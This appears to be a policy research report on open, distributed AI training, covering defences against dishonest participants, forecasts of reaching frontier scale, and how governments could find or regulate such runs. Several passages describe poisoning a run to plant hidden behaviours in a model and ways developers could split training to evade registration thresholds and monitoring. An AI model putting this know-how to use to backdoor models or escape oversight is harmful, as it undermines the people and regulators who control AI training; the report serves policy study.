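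This design limits what a dishonest participant can do, but other participants' models can still learn from poisoned answers. In "Hail to the Thief", Blagoev and colleagues showed such answers spreading from one model to others, and they name RL Swarm as an example of the kind of learning they attacked. RL Swarm is still experimental, and participants earn points for taking part, which gives them some reason to fake work.

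RL Swarm, INTELLECT-2 and Teutonic all avoid averaging strangers' updates into one shared model, so security may affect what developers ask strangers to do more than whether they let them join. But there is a simpler explanation for RL Swarm and INTELLECT-2, which use reinforcement learning. Blagoev and colleagues note that participants in this kind of training only need to exchange answers, which are far smaller than gradients. A developer worried only about slow connections might have chosen the same design.

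CrowdGPT is at a much earlier stage. As of December 2026, its *Crowd-v1* was a model with about 658 million parameters, set to random starting values and ready for volunteers to train together. Volunteers can use a checksum to confirm that they have downloaded the right starting model, but not to check whether another volunteer's update is honest. If the project's software has no other protection, one volunteer might be able to ruin the model, and CrowdGPT would then be a good test of how soon attackers find a small open run.

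The Decentralization Research Center's October 2026 survey of alternatives to concentrated AI, which drew on 36 interviews and nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards, found that frontier-scale training was still concentrated. This gives some reassurance that the table has not missed a very large open run. Open projects are more common than the table suggests, but most of those it omits are small or rely on strangers for contributions that are easier to check than pseudo-gradients.

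## Could an open run reach frontier scale?

Open runs would have to grow about a thousandfold to match today's largest training runs, which are also growing. In a December 2025 analysis, Epoch AI concluded that training at frontier scale over the internet is technically feasible, but that the projects attempting it are unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade. Malicious participants play almost no part in that forecast. Defending against them would delay open runs only a little if it just raised the cost of training, but far longer if it limited how many strangers could join a run.

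### A thousandfold gap

The largest internet runs that Epoch AI knew of, some of them whitelisted, had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of its estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Internet runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs grew about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

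Epoch AI argues that frontier scale is feasible, starting with the point that INTELLECT-1 did little to save bandwidth. Sending 4 bits per number instead of 8, and only a quarter of the numbers, would allow a model eight times as large. Larger models need more text, so training it well would take about 64 times as much computing. Exchanging updates while the machines keep training would allow the model to double in size again, which would quadruple the computing. Together these steps would bring the total to 256 times INTELLECT-1's, or about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about a thirtieth of Grok 4's total, and closing the gap would require methods that nobody has yet combined at such a scale.

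### What changed in 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still puts frontier growth at fivefold a year. The largest known data centre now has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 processors, compared with about 300,000 for the largest a year earlier. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, is still the largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its data, but newer models have probably passed it. Two educated guesses are about 10²⁷ operations for Anthropic's Mythos, from a comment on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI*, and 1.3 × 10²⁷ for the largest model of 2026, from *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*.

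Covenant-72B, an open run, used 4.8 × 10²³ operations. In May 2026, Rahman still listed it as the largest published run based on DiLoCo. The gap is a factor of about 1,000 against Grok 4 and about 2,700 against the higher of the two guesses.

Open runs have also fallen behind the 20-fold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI projected. Compute grew eightfold in the 16 months between INTELLECT-1, which finished in November 2024, and Covenant-72B, which was out by March 2026. That is almost fivefold a year, no faster than the frontier. Growth of 20-fold a year from INTELLECT-1 would have led to a run of about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations by late 2026, 50 times the size of Covenant-72B. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but the 20-fold rate was also unreliable because it started from the tiny projects of 2020.

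### Where the computing might come from

Epoch AI compared open training with two networks that strangers have already built. One is Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins for medical research, which reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. At that rate, it would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly as many as training GPT-4 took. Kryś and colleagues put Folding@home's peak at 280,000 graphics cards, whereas Pluralis-8B had room for 60 volunteers' machines at a time.

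Bitcoin's network uses about $30 billion of specialised equipment. That equipment can't train a language model, but the same money would pay for an AI data centre drawing about a gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

From these comparisons, Epoch AI infers that open runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their present computing power, and that their fast growth could last three to six years. The second estimate looks like a mistake, because at the runs' growth rate of 20-fold a year, they would reach those limits in 1.3 to 2.8 years. Three to six years fits growth of fourfold a year, which is the rate at which the gap was shrinking.

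Because of this difference, even a pool the size of Bitcoin's would run out before open runs caught up. Open runs would reach 3 × 10²⁷ operations in late 2028. By then the frontier would be at about 5 × 10²⁸ on Epoch AI's trend, or 2 × 10²⁸ on the forecast in *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*.

Both networks also grew under easier conditions than an open training run would face. A false result in Folding@home spoils only that simulation, and anyone in the Bitcoin network can check a solved puzzle almost instantly. The networks' size shows that strangers will contribute a lot of hardware, but not that 280,000 of them could safely train one model.

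Plenty of suitable hardware exists outside the leading AI developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. But five large technology companies held about 71% of the world total, according to Epoch AI. The quickest way to assemble a very large run would be to sign up a few owners of that size, all of them known to the organiser. That would make it a vetted consortium rather than an open run, even if someone had solved the problem of checking strangers.

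A single company has an even easier path. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations spread over 23 American sites. The company would connect them with its own fibre-optic network for about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

### Would distrust stop a large run?

Epoch AI lists unreliable, mixed hardware and problems of "trust and coordination" among the difficulties of internet training, and believes that neither will ultimately prevent training at scale. It supports this only for the hardware, with a footnote citing SWARM and Tasklets as examples of engineering for networks of mixed machines that join and leave. It gives no evidence about participants who lie.

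Epoch AI's judgement may still be right, even though Covenant-72B, which was in training when it was published, has since finished with strangers supplying the updates. That run averaged about 17 accepted updates per round, while a run on the scale of Folding@home or Bitcoin might have thousands of participants.

A run that had money and offers of hardware, but turned people away because it could not check their work, would be good evidence that Epoch AI is wrong. IOTA comes closest, although overload contributed to its failure. A list of attacks would not be enough, since developers can repair a system and try again. A sceptic could also measure how the computing needed for checking grows with the number of participants. If it grew faster than the computing they brought, then beyond some size an open run would gain nothing from admitting more of them. Nobody has published such measurements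 for a large run.

### How much delay security overhead would cause

Suppose open runs are a factor G behind the frontier and gain on it by a factor r each year. They catch up after

T = ln G / ln r

years. With G = 1,000 and r = 20/5 = 4, T is 6.91/1.39, or about 5 years. Epoch AI's five and a half years corresponds to a gap of about 2,000.

If security multiplies the computing a run needs by k, the gap to close grows from G to kG, which adds ln k / ln r years. The table shows this delay for the methods described earlier, assuming their computing overhead stays the same at frontier scale.

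| Protection | Computing needed | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping and random checks, as in BTARD | 1.1 times | About a month |
| Doing all the work twice | 2 times | 0.5 years |
| Verde with two trainers | 3.3 times | 0.9 years |
| A tenfold overhead | 10 times | 1.7 years |
| A zero-knowledge proof of every step | 1,000 times | 5 years |

The delays are short because a project that grows fourfold every year soon makes up for a fixed overhead. By this calculation, Epoch AI is right to treat trust as a secondary problem. Only a method with as much overhead as proving every step would double the wait.

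### If runs admit fewer strangers

The calculation assumes that security concerns don't affect the growth rate. But open runs grow largely by adding machines, and an organiser who can't check newcomers has a reason to add fewer.

Suppose caution halves the yearly growth of open runs, from 20-fold to tenfold. The gap then shrinks only twofold a year, so the time to catch up is T = ln 1,000 / ln 2, or about 10 years. That is five years longer than at 20-fold growth, whereas doubling the compute needed for training added only six months. If open runs grow fivefold a year, the same rate as the frontier, they never catch up, however little compute their defences use.

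Growth from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B was at roughly this fivefold pace, but caution probably didn't set the pace, since Covenant-72B was short of participants. Cruz points out that Covenant-72B's design limits the model to a size that the smallest admitted machine can hold.

Security could become a tighter limit if hardware requirements fell and thousands of people applied, because a single validator could not test all their updates.

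### Why more copies learn less

Adding participants also makes training less efficient, even if they are all honest. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured this for DiLoCo by varying the number of copies of a model trained on a fixed amount of text. With eight copies, the final loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for a model with 35 million parameters, and 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion. The penalty shrinks as models grow, but loss falls so slowly with scale that even 1.1% is significant. By their formula for ordinary training, making up that difference takes about a quarter more computing.

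Epoch AI uses a higher figure from the same experiments, 1.5 times the computing for going from one copy to eight. If every further eightfold increase multiplies the computing by 1.5 again, 10,000 copies need 1.5^4.4, or about six times as much computing as a single site. That would add 1.3 years to the catch-up time, more than doing all the work twice would.

This is a long extrapolation from eight copies. In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) tested up to 96 copies of a 512-million-parameter model. They found that the results depended heavily on the optimizer, the rule each machine uses to turn gradients into changes to the model. Standard optimizers rescale gradients before they are averaged. With more copies, each machine works from less text and gets a noisier gradient, and averaging these gradients after rescaling gives a different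 step from averaging them before.

Using 96 copies raised the loss by 12% with AdamW, a standard optimizer, but by only 2.1% with a newer one called SPlus. That is not much more than the 1.7% increase with AdamW and eight copies. Better methods might remove much of the penalty, though nobody has tried them with thousands of copies or a very large model.

Rahman is more pessimistic than Epoch AI. In one scenario with 625 sites, training is only 15% as efficient as in a single cluster, mostly because the copies of the model diverge. That estimate is extrapolated from experiments with at most 16 copies. It also assumes that one developer owns all the machines, so it leaves out the overhead of securing an open run.

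Noisier gradients help attackers too. If a run spreads the same batch of text over ten times as many participants, each honest participant's gradient has ten times the variance. The minimum worst-case error that Bareilles and colleagues calculated is proportional to that variance, so the possible damage grows even if the attacker fraction stays at 10%. A larger batch would offset this, and Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo works well with large batches, but increasing the batch size eventually brings diminishing returns.

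A run can also use fewer copies of the model by splitting each copy across several machines in a pipeline, as Rahman does in the largest scenarios, but pipelines are harder to defend.

### A larger prize for attackers

A frontier-class model would be a more valuable target than Covenant-72B, but gaining control of its training by joining the run would also cost more. Supplying half of the accepted updates throughout Covenant-72B's training would have cost about $1 million. At the same prices, doing this in a run a thousand times as large would cost about $1 billion.

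Planting a hidden behaviour might take a much smaller share of the accepted work. If 1% were enough, an attacker would need about $16 million, which many governments and some criminal groups could afford.

The trusted roles would be even more tempting targets at frontier scale. The model a validator controls would be worth much more, but bribing the validator's operator or breaking into its machine need not cost more. An open run that grew a thousandfold and still relied on one validator would be more exposed to attacks through that validator, even as it became better protected against its participants.

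### Capable models that trail the frontier

A model can be dangerous or useful without being frontier-class. The computing used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year, but a model that can find flaws in software, for example, can still do harm after better ones appear. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability also falls as training methods improve, threefold a year by the estimate Rahman uses. The LessWrong post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* suggests a much higher rate for developers catching up with others.

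Suppose some worrying ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, about 200 times Covenant-72B's total. If open runs grow fivefold a year and the requirement falls threefold a year, the gap shrinks 15-fold each year, and open runs reach the ability in about two years even though they never gain on the frontier. If they grow only twofold a year, they take about three years. A tenfold security overhead would delay the faster-growing runs by about ten months.

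This assumes that open projects adopt better methods as soon as they appear, but so far they have lagged. Covenant-72B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, with a little over half the computing power. Two years of threefold annual improvement should have cut the requirement to about a ninth.

The amount of computing used to train a model is also an unreliable guide to its ability. In Dendrite Holdings' comparison on 11 tests, Consilience averaged 39.7% and INTELLECT-1 45.4%, although Consilience had used almost five times as much computing. Both were far from the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Grok 4 at 147 and GPT-5 at 150, and newer models have since surpassed them.

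Epoch AI nevertheless expects that open runs won't trail very far behind, because hardware and training methods keep improving. Open projects can also start from a capable model that someone else released, as INTELLECT-2 did.

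## What governments can reach in a distributed run

Organisers of an open run have to advertise it so that strangers can join. Prime Intellect, Covenant AI and Pluralis all published their hardware requirements and invited people to take part. A government could have found any of these runs with a web search and contacted the company behind it. A developer who secretly spreads a run across its own machines leaves far less to find. How far distributed computing puts advanced training beyond governments' reach therefore depends a lot on whether the participants are strangers or partners.

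### How training could escape control

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why governments regulate AI through computing power: large training runs are easy to detect, suppliers can refuse to sell the chips, and the number of operations can be measured and roughly indicates what a model can do.

Distributed training makes it harder for governments to detect a large run through electricity use, chip sales or cloud providers. Small sites don't use enough electricity to stand out. If a run accepts consumer graphics cards, participants can buy them in ordinary shops. A developer can also divide a run between several cloud companies so that none of them sees the total. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring", after "structuring", the practice of splitting bank deposits to stay below reporting limits.

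A leaderless network might also have no operator whom a government could order to shut it down. Kryś and colleagues are particularly concerned about networks that run the finished model as well as train it. Anyone can download an open model today, but serving it to many people takes expensive clusters, which authorities can act against. A network of small machines would have no such clusters. Long adds that stopping the network would require nearly all participants to leave at about the same time, and those earning money from a successful model would be reluctant to do so.

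Clark (2024) argued early on, in *Import AI 380*, that it will be hard to control who trains AI. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents this loss of control as a goal, since open training would let small groups get around the concentration of computing power that governance relies on. Mueller, whom Ansari cites as the strongest sceptic, argues that AI runs on ordinary distributed computing, so governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. That would be true if any computer could be used for advanced training, but such training still depends on chips from a handful of factories.

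Epoch AI argues more narrowly that if a government can enforce its rules only in large data centres, it can control only models that are too large to train over the internet. Training Covenant-72B over the internet took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, so such a government might already struggle to enforce a rule that applied from 10²³ operations upward. For now, it could still enforce one that started at 10²⁶.

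### Most of the chips are still easy to find

Heim and Pilz told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even across several sites. Governments could track these companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies could share information about customers who rent from several of them. Heim and Pilz also expected the fibre-optic cables between sites to reveal a secret network. That argument now looks weaker, because newer training methods work over ordinary internet connections.

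Kryś and colleagues point out that these methods change how developers can use computing power but don't reduce the amount they need. Large companies can adopt any improvement open projects discover, and they have far more chips. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls to remain useful.

Barnett (2026) agrees in *The Closing Window* that most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, but warns that even a small untracked share might be enough for a large run. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million Nvidia H100 processors worldwide in late 2025. One per cent of these, or 157,000, running at 30% of their rated speed, would perform about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, close to Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. Spreading the processors over many sites would waste much of that computation, but a registry would still have to be nearly complete to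 rule out such a run.

Barnett, like Rahman, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. He considers advances in distributed training difficult to reverse, and better training methods in general almost impossible to reverse. If dangerous models can eventually be trained on only a few chips, nobody will have to distribute the training to hide it.

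### Points of control in an open run

**Validators.** One validator chose the updates for Covenant-72B. An authority could have ordered whoever ran it to stop, to keep records of who sent which updates, or to reject certain accounts. But every participant had a full copy of the model, so someone in another country could have set up a new validator and continued the run. Better Byzantine tolerance would remove this point of control, as in BTARD, where the peers check one another instead of relying on a validator.

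Pluralis admitted every machine in its run through a server called the Authorizer. A government could have made the company check identities, exclude particular people, or end the run by no longer renewing credentials. The volunteers could not easily have continued without Pluralis, because they held only the middle layers of the model. Splitting a model into a pipeline can therefore make a run easier for a government to stop, although it also makes the run harder to defend against malicious participants.

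Better tolerance of malicious participants would weaken the case for an admission server but not remove it. Pluralis also used the Authorizer to limit how many machines could join and to assign them to stages. A run without a gatekeeper would still need deposits, probation or some other way to deter people from creating extra accounts.

**Storage providers.** Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through Cloudflare, and INTELLECT-2's workers downloaded the model from Prime Intellect's relay servers. An authority could order a storage company to close the accounts. The run could move to another provider, but would lose time with every move. Byzantine tolerance wouldn't help, because it only deals with false data. Direct connections between participants would remove this point of control, and INTELLECT-1's nodes already used them.

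Most participants who earn tokens have to sell them to pay for hardware and electricity, so an authority could require exchanges to identify the sellers or to stop trading a token. It could also approach the three people who approve upgrades to Bittensor. These measures would not affect Pluralis-8B's volunteers, who seem to have worked without pay. But Long argues that volunteers alone can't supply enough computing power for a frontier model, so the largest open runs would probably depend on payment. Better tolerance of malicious participants would not change that, and might even make paid runs more common, since easier checks would make it safer to pay strangers.

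**Chip sellers.** In October 2022 and October 2023, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Such controls limit access to chips, which better Byzantine tolerance would not help anyone obtain. Ansari notes that the controls alone can't show where a chip goes after its sale, or who uses it through a cloud service. A registry of owners would help, and Rahman expects one that also verified chips' locations to be highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against states. But today's chips lack this function, and many could not be upgraded. A registry of data-centre chips would also miss most of Pluralis-8B's volunteers.

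**Cloud hosts.** Cloud companies already record which chips a customer rents and for how long, so that they can bill for them. Ansari thinks these records can be used for governance now. The companies could also check who their customers are. A 2023 US executive order required this for foreign customers until the government revoked it in January 2025. Researchers have built software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody has tested it systematically on customers who disguise their work. Cloud companies could have reported INTELLECT-1 and Orion-100B, which ran on rented servers, but they could not have reported a graphics card in someone's home. Better tolerance of malicious participants would not change what a cloud company can see.

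Much better defences would remove only the validator and part of the reason for an admission server. An authority could still reach the companies behind the runs. Kryś and colleagues estimate that six start-ups in this field had raised about $145 million from investors by mid-2025. Such companies have offices, bank accounts and directors who can receive a court order.

### Sabotage as an emergency brake

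A cruder option for governments is to sabotage a run that has weak protection against malicious participants. Long suggests that outsiders who considered a run dangerous could join it repeatedly and send bad updates until it failed. This would make no economic sense for an ordinary participant, but a government might accept the expense in an emergency.

A government could not rely on sabotage to slow or stop a distributed run. By the earlier estimate, renting ten of Covenant-72B's 20 places for the last 90 rounds would have cost about $16,000, plus the cost of earning good ratings first. But the operator could have restored a saved copy of the model and rejected the accounts responsible, so the government would have had to keep attacking. Criminals and rival developers could use the same weakness. Sabotaging further training also would not remove any copies of a capable model that participants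 already had.

Better Byzantine tolerance would remove this option. Long thinks that if checks were nearly perfect and took little compute, outsiders might be left only with physical measures such as cutting communications. That is too strong for the runs to date, because an authority could have contacted the company in charge. It would be more accurate for a network with no operator and members in many countries.

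### Partners who don't need protection from one another

Most open runs have so far kept an operator or validator because they tolerate malicious participants poorly, and an authority can contact that party. This supports the idea that open runs will remain governable for some time. The same reasoning does not apply to runs by a company with many sites, a state, or a consortium whose members trust one another, because these have no strangers to check.

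Companies are already improving this kind of training. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that trains across distant data centres and keeps working when hardware fails, which matters to any company with thousands of machines.

Rahman studied how a wealthy developer could evade regulation, assuming ordinary internet connections and the strictest monitoring proposal he could find. He estimated that the developer could exceed the EU's 10²⁵ threshold with about $31 million of hardware and California's 10²⁶ threshold with about $3.8 billion, without any site large enough to require registration. Distributing the training roughly triples the cost at the lower threshold.

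The resulting models would be worse than the totals suggest. The machines would have to perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations to reach an effective total of 10²⁶, because some of the work is lost when copies of the model drift apart. Small sites would also force the developer to train too small a model for too long. Rahman estimates that the result would be only about as good as a model trained efficiently in one place with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so secrecy would waste more than nine-tenths of the computing. These figures are extrapolated far beyond any published experiment, but they suggest that a state or a very large company could afford a serious secret run, while most start-ups could not.

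If a consortium of ten universities trained a model in public, an authority could question each of them, but a secret consortium of companies or governments would be almost as hard to find as a single developer's secret run. Better Byzantine tolerance could help consortia form, because rivals who only partly trust one another could pool their machines without choosing one member to check everyone's work. BTARD's proof assumes a fixed list of peers and an honest majority, which fits ten known organisations better than a changing crowd.

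### How a secret run might come to light

The organizers of a secret run still have to trust people, even if they can trust their machines. Technicians have to buy, install and repair hardware at many sites, and any of them could report the run. Suppose 500 people know enough to report it, and each has a 0.5% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%.

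Rahman therefore recommends rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers. He rates these as highly effective against private groups but much less effective against states, whose employees another country may be unable to protect. Short-notice inspections could help with both. Evidence found at one site might expose the rest, but inspectors would need to visit several sites at once because training with newer methods can continue without some of the sites.

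MIRI has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and require owners to register any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a gap in this proposal. The agreement would ban secret distributed training, but a developer could use many small sites and deny that any one of them was part of a larger run.

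The institute closed part of the gap by also requiring registration above 1,280 gigabytes of fast accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. To avoid registration, a developer would then need about five times as many sites. MIRI first estimated that this would nearly double the cost of evasion, but Rahman's later paper estimates an increase of about 50% for a 10²⁵ run. Discovery also becomes more likely because more sites require more purchases and staff.

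The rule would affect open runs too. Each participant in Covenant-72B was expected to have at least eight B200s. By Rahman's figures for chips of that generation, eight of them together have about 18 times the computing power of an H100 and 1,536 gigabytes of memory, so every participant would have had to register under either version of the rule. The run would have been legal, but monitored.

Researchers disagree about whether monitoring internet traffic would reveal a distributed run. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious transfers, though he admits that a skilled developer might hide them. Kryś and colleagues think cloud companies could spot patterns if they shared information. Rahman considers traffic monitoring almost useless because encrypted updates can look like ordinary household traffic. His argument is more convincing for small sites, since recent methods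 were designed to send very little data.

Monitoring the chips would give better evidence, but much of the technology is years away. Ansari cites an estimate that hardware to count a chip's operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Until then, governments would have to rely on purchase records, cloud companies and informants, which could last into the early 2030s.

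### Which runs the law already covers

The EU bases its thresholds on the total computing used to train a model, not on where the machines are. The European Commission (2025) treats a model that can generate language as general-purpose in its guidelines if its training took more than 10²³ operations. The law presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. Dividing a run among a thousand participants may hide the total, but it does not change these duties.

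California's SB 53 covers developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Rahman, they must publish certain information and report incidents, and face penalties of up to $1 million for violations. None of the open or whitelisted runs comes close:

| Run | Operations | Above 10²³? | Growth needed to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | Yes | 21 times |
| Psyche Consilience | 2.9 × 10²³ | Yes | 34 times |
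| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | No | 170 times |
| Pluralis-8B | 3.1 × 10²² | No | 320 times |
| Orion-100B | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | No | 15,000 times |

Each run would have to grow another tenfold to reach California's threshold. Consilience may not count as general-purpose under the EU's rules even though it passed 10²³ operations, because the Commission makes an exception for models that can't competently perform a wide range of tasks, and Consilience did no better than guessing on MMLU. INTELLECT-2 started from another company's model, so Prime Intellect would become the new model's provider only if its changes took more than about a third of the computing used for the original. Two weeks of reinforcement learning probably fell far short of that.

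The Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before training starts. An open run's organisers can do this without knowing how many people will join, because the total depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of training text, which they choose in advance. Having more participants only shortens the time the run takes.

### Who is responsible when nobody owns the run?

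Under EU law, a model's provider is the person or body that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Publishing a model for download as part of a commercial activity counts as putting it on the market, even if the download is free. When a group has a model developed jointly, the Commission says the provider is usually the group's coordinator but may be the group itself. Covenant AI organised the training run for Covenant-72B and released the model, so it is the most likely provider, and someone who contributed a few updates almost certainly is not one.

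The duties at this level are light. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of free and open-source models do not have to supply technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. They lose the exemption if they charge for access, and it does not cover models in the most advanced class. Long's proposed networks would probably not qualify for the exemption, because nobody could download the model and only people with credentials earned or bought from participants could use it.

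Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order changes and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A fine that size threatens a start-up, but a leaderless network might have no bank account to take the money from, and the Commission would first have to decide who belonged to it.

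Businesses that use the model could be easier to reach. If a developer clearly excludes the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the model's provider. But if the developer is a leaderless network that never mentions the EU, the network formally remains the provider. In that case, the Commission could apply its rules on AI products to the seller, but would have nobody to carry out the duties for the model itself.

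Contests such as Teutonic, in which each winner improves the previous winner's model, could create another gap. Many of these changes may take less than a third of the original computing, so hundreds of them could produce a much more capable model without making any single contestant its provider. The organiser would be the obvious candidate for provider if it published the result under its own name. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so a court might have to decide who the provider is.

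### What governments would lose by closing open runs

Open training could spread power over AI more widely. Long warns that if a few companies supply the models behind most school tutoring, for example, they will influence how a generation understands the world. He also argues that smaller countries could contribute computing power to a shared model and have a say in its design without paying for a frontier data centre. Kryś and colleagues suggest that hospitals or companies in different countries could help train a model without handing over their private records, which could make the model more useful in their fields.

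In the runs so far, though, Covenant AI and Pluralis chose the data and the design. Long also expects open training to remove the risk of secretly poisoned models, because everyone can see the data and methods. But people who can see these still can't tell what each participant actually sent, and in the "Ghost in the Cloud" experiments one participant was enough to plant a hidden behaviour.

Wider access is a stronger argument for open runs if companies stop releasing their models. At present, anyone can download models that companies trained in their own data centres, and some are far better than Covenant-72B. But Long doubts that companies will keep giving away models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to train. If he is right, open runs could become one of the few sources of models that people can study and adapt freely.

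Strict controls on chips have their own dangers. Ansari notes that an oppressive government could misuse a chip registry, and that established AI companies could use regulation to shut out competitors. Countries that import their chips would also have reason to fear a system that let the United States disable those chips remotely.

Kryś and colleagues recommend judging open training by how much risk it adds beyond what people can already do. They think governments may not need to intervene if open models stay far behind the frontier and society has time to build defences. The EU's thresholds fit this approach fairly well. Covenant AI could train a model with 20 times as many operations before the EU presumed that the model belonged to the most advanced class.
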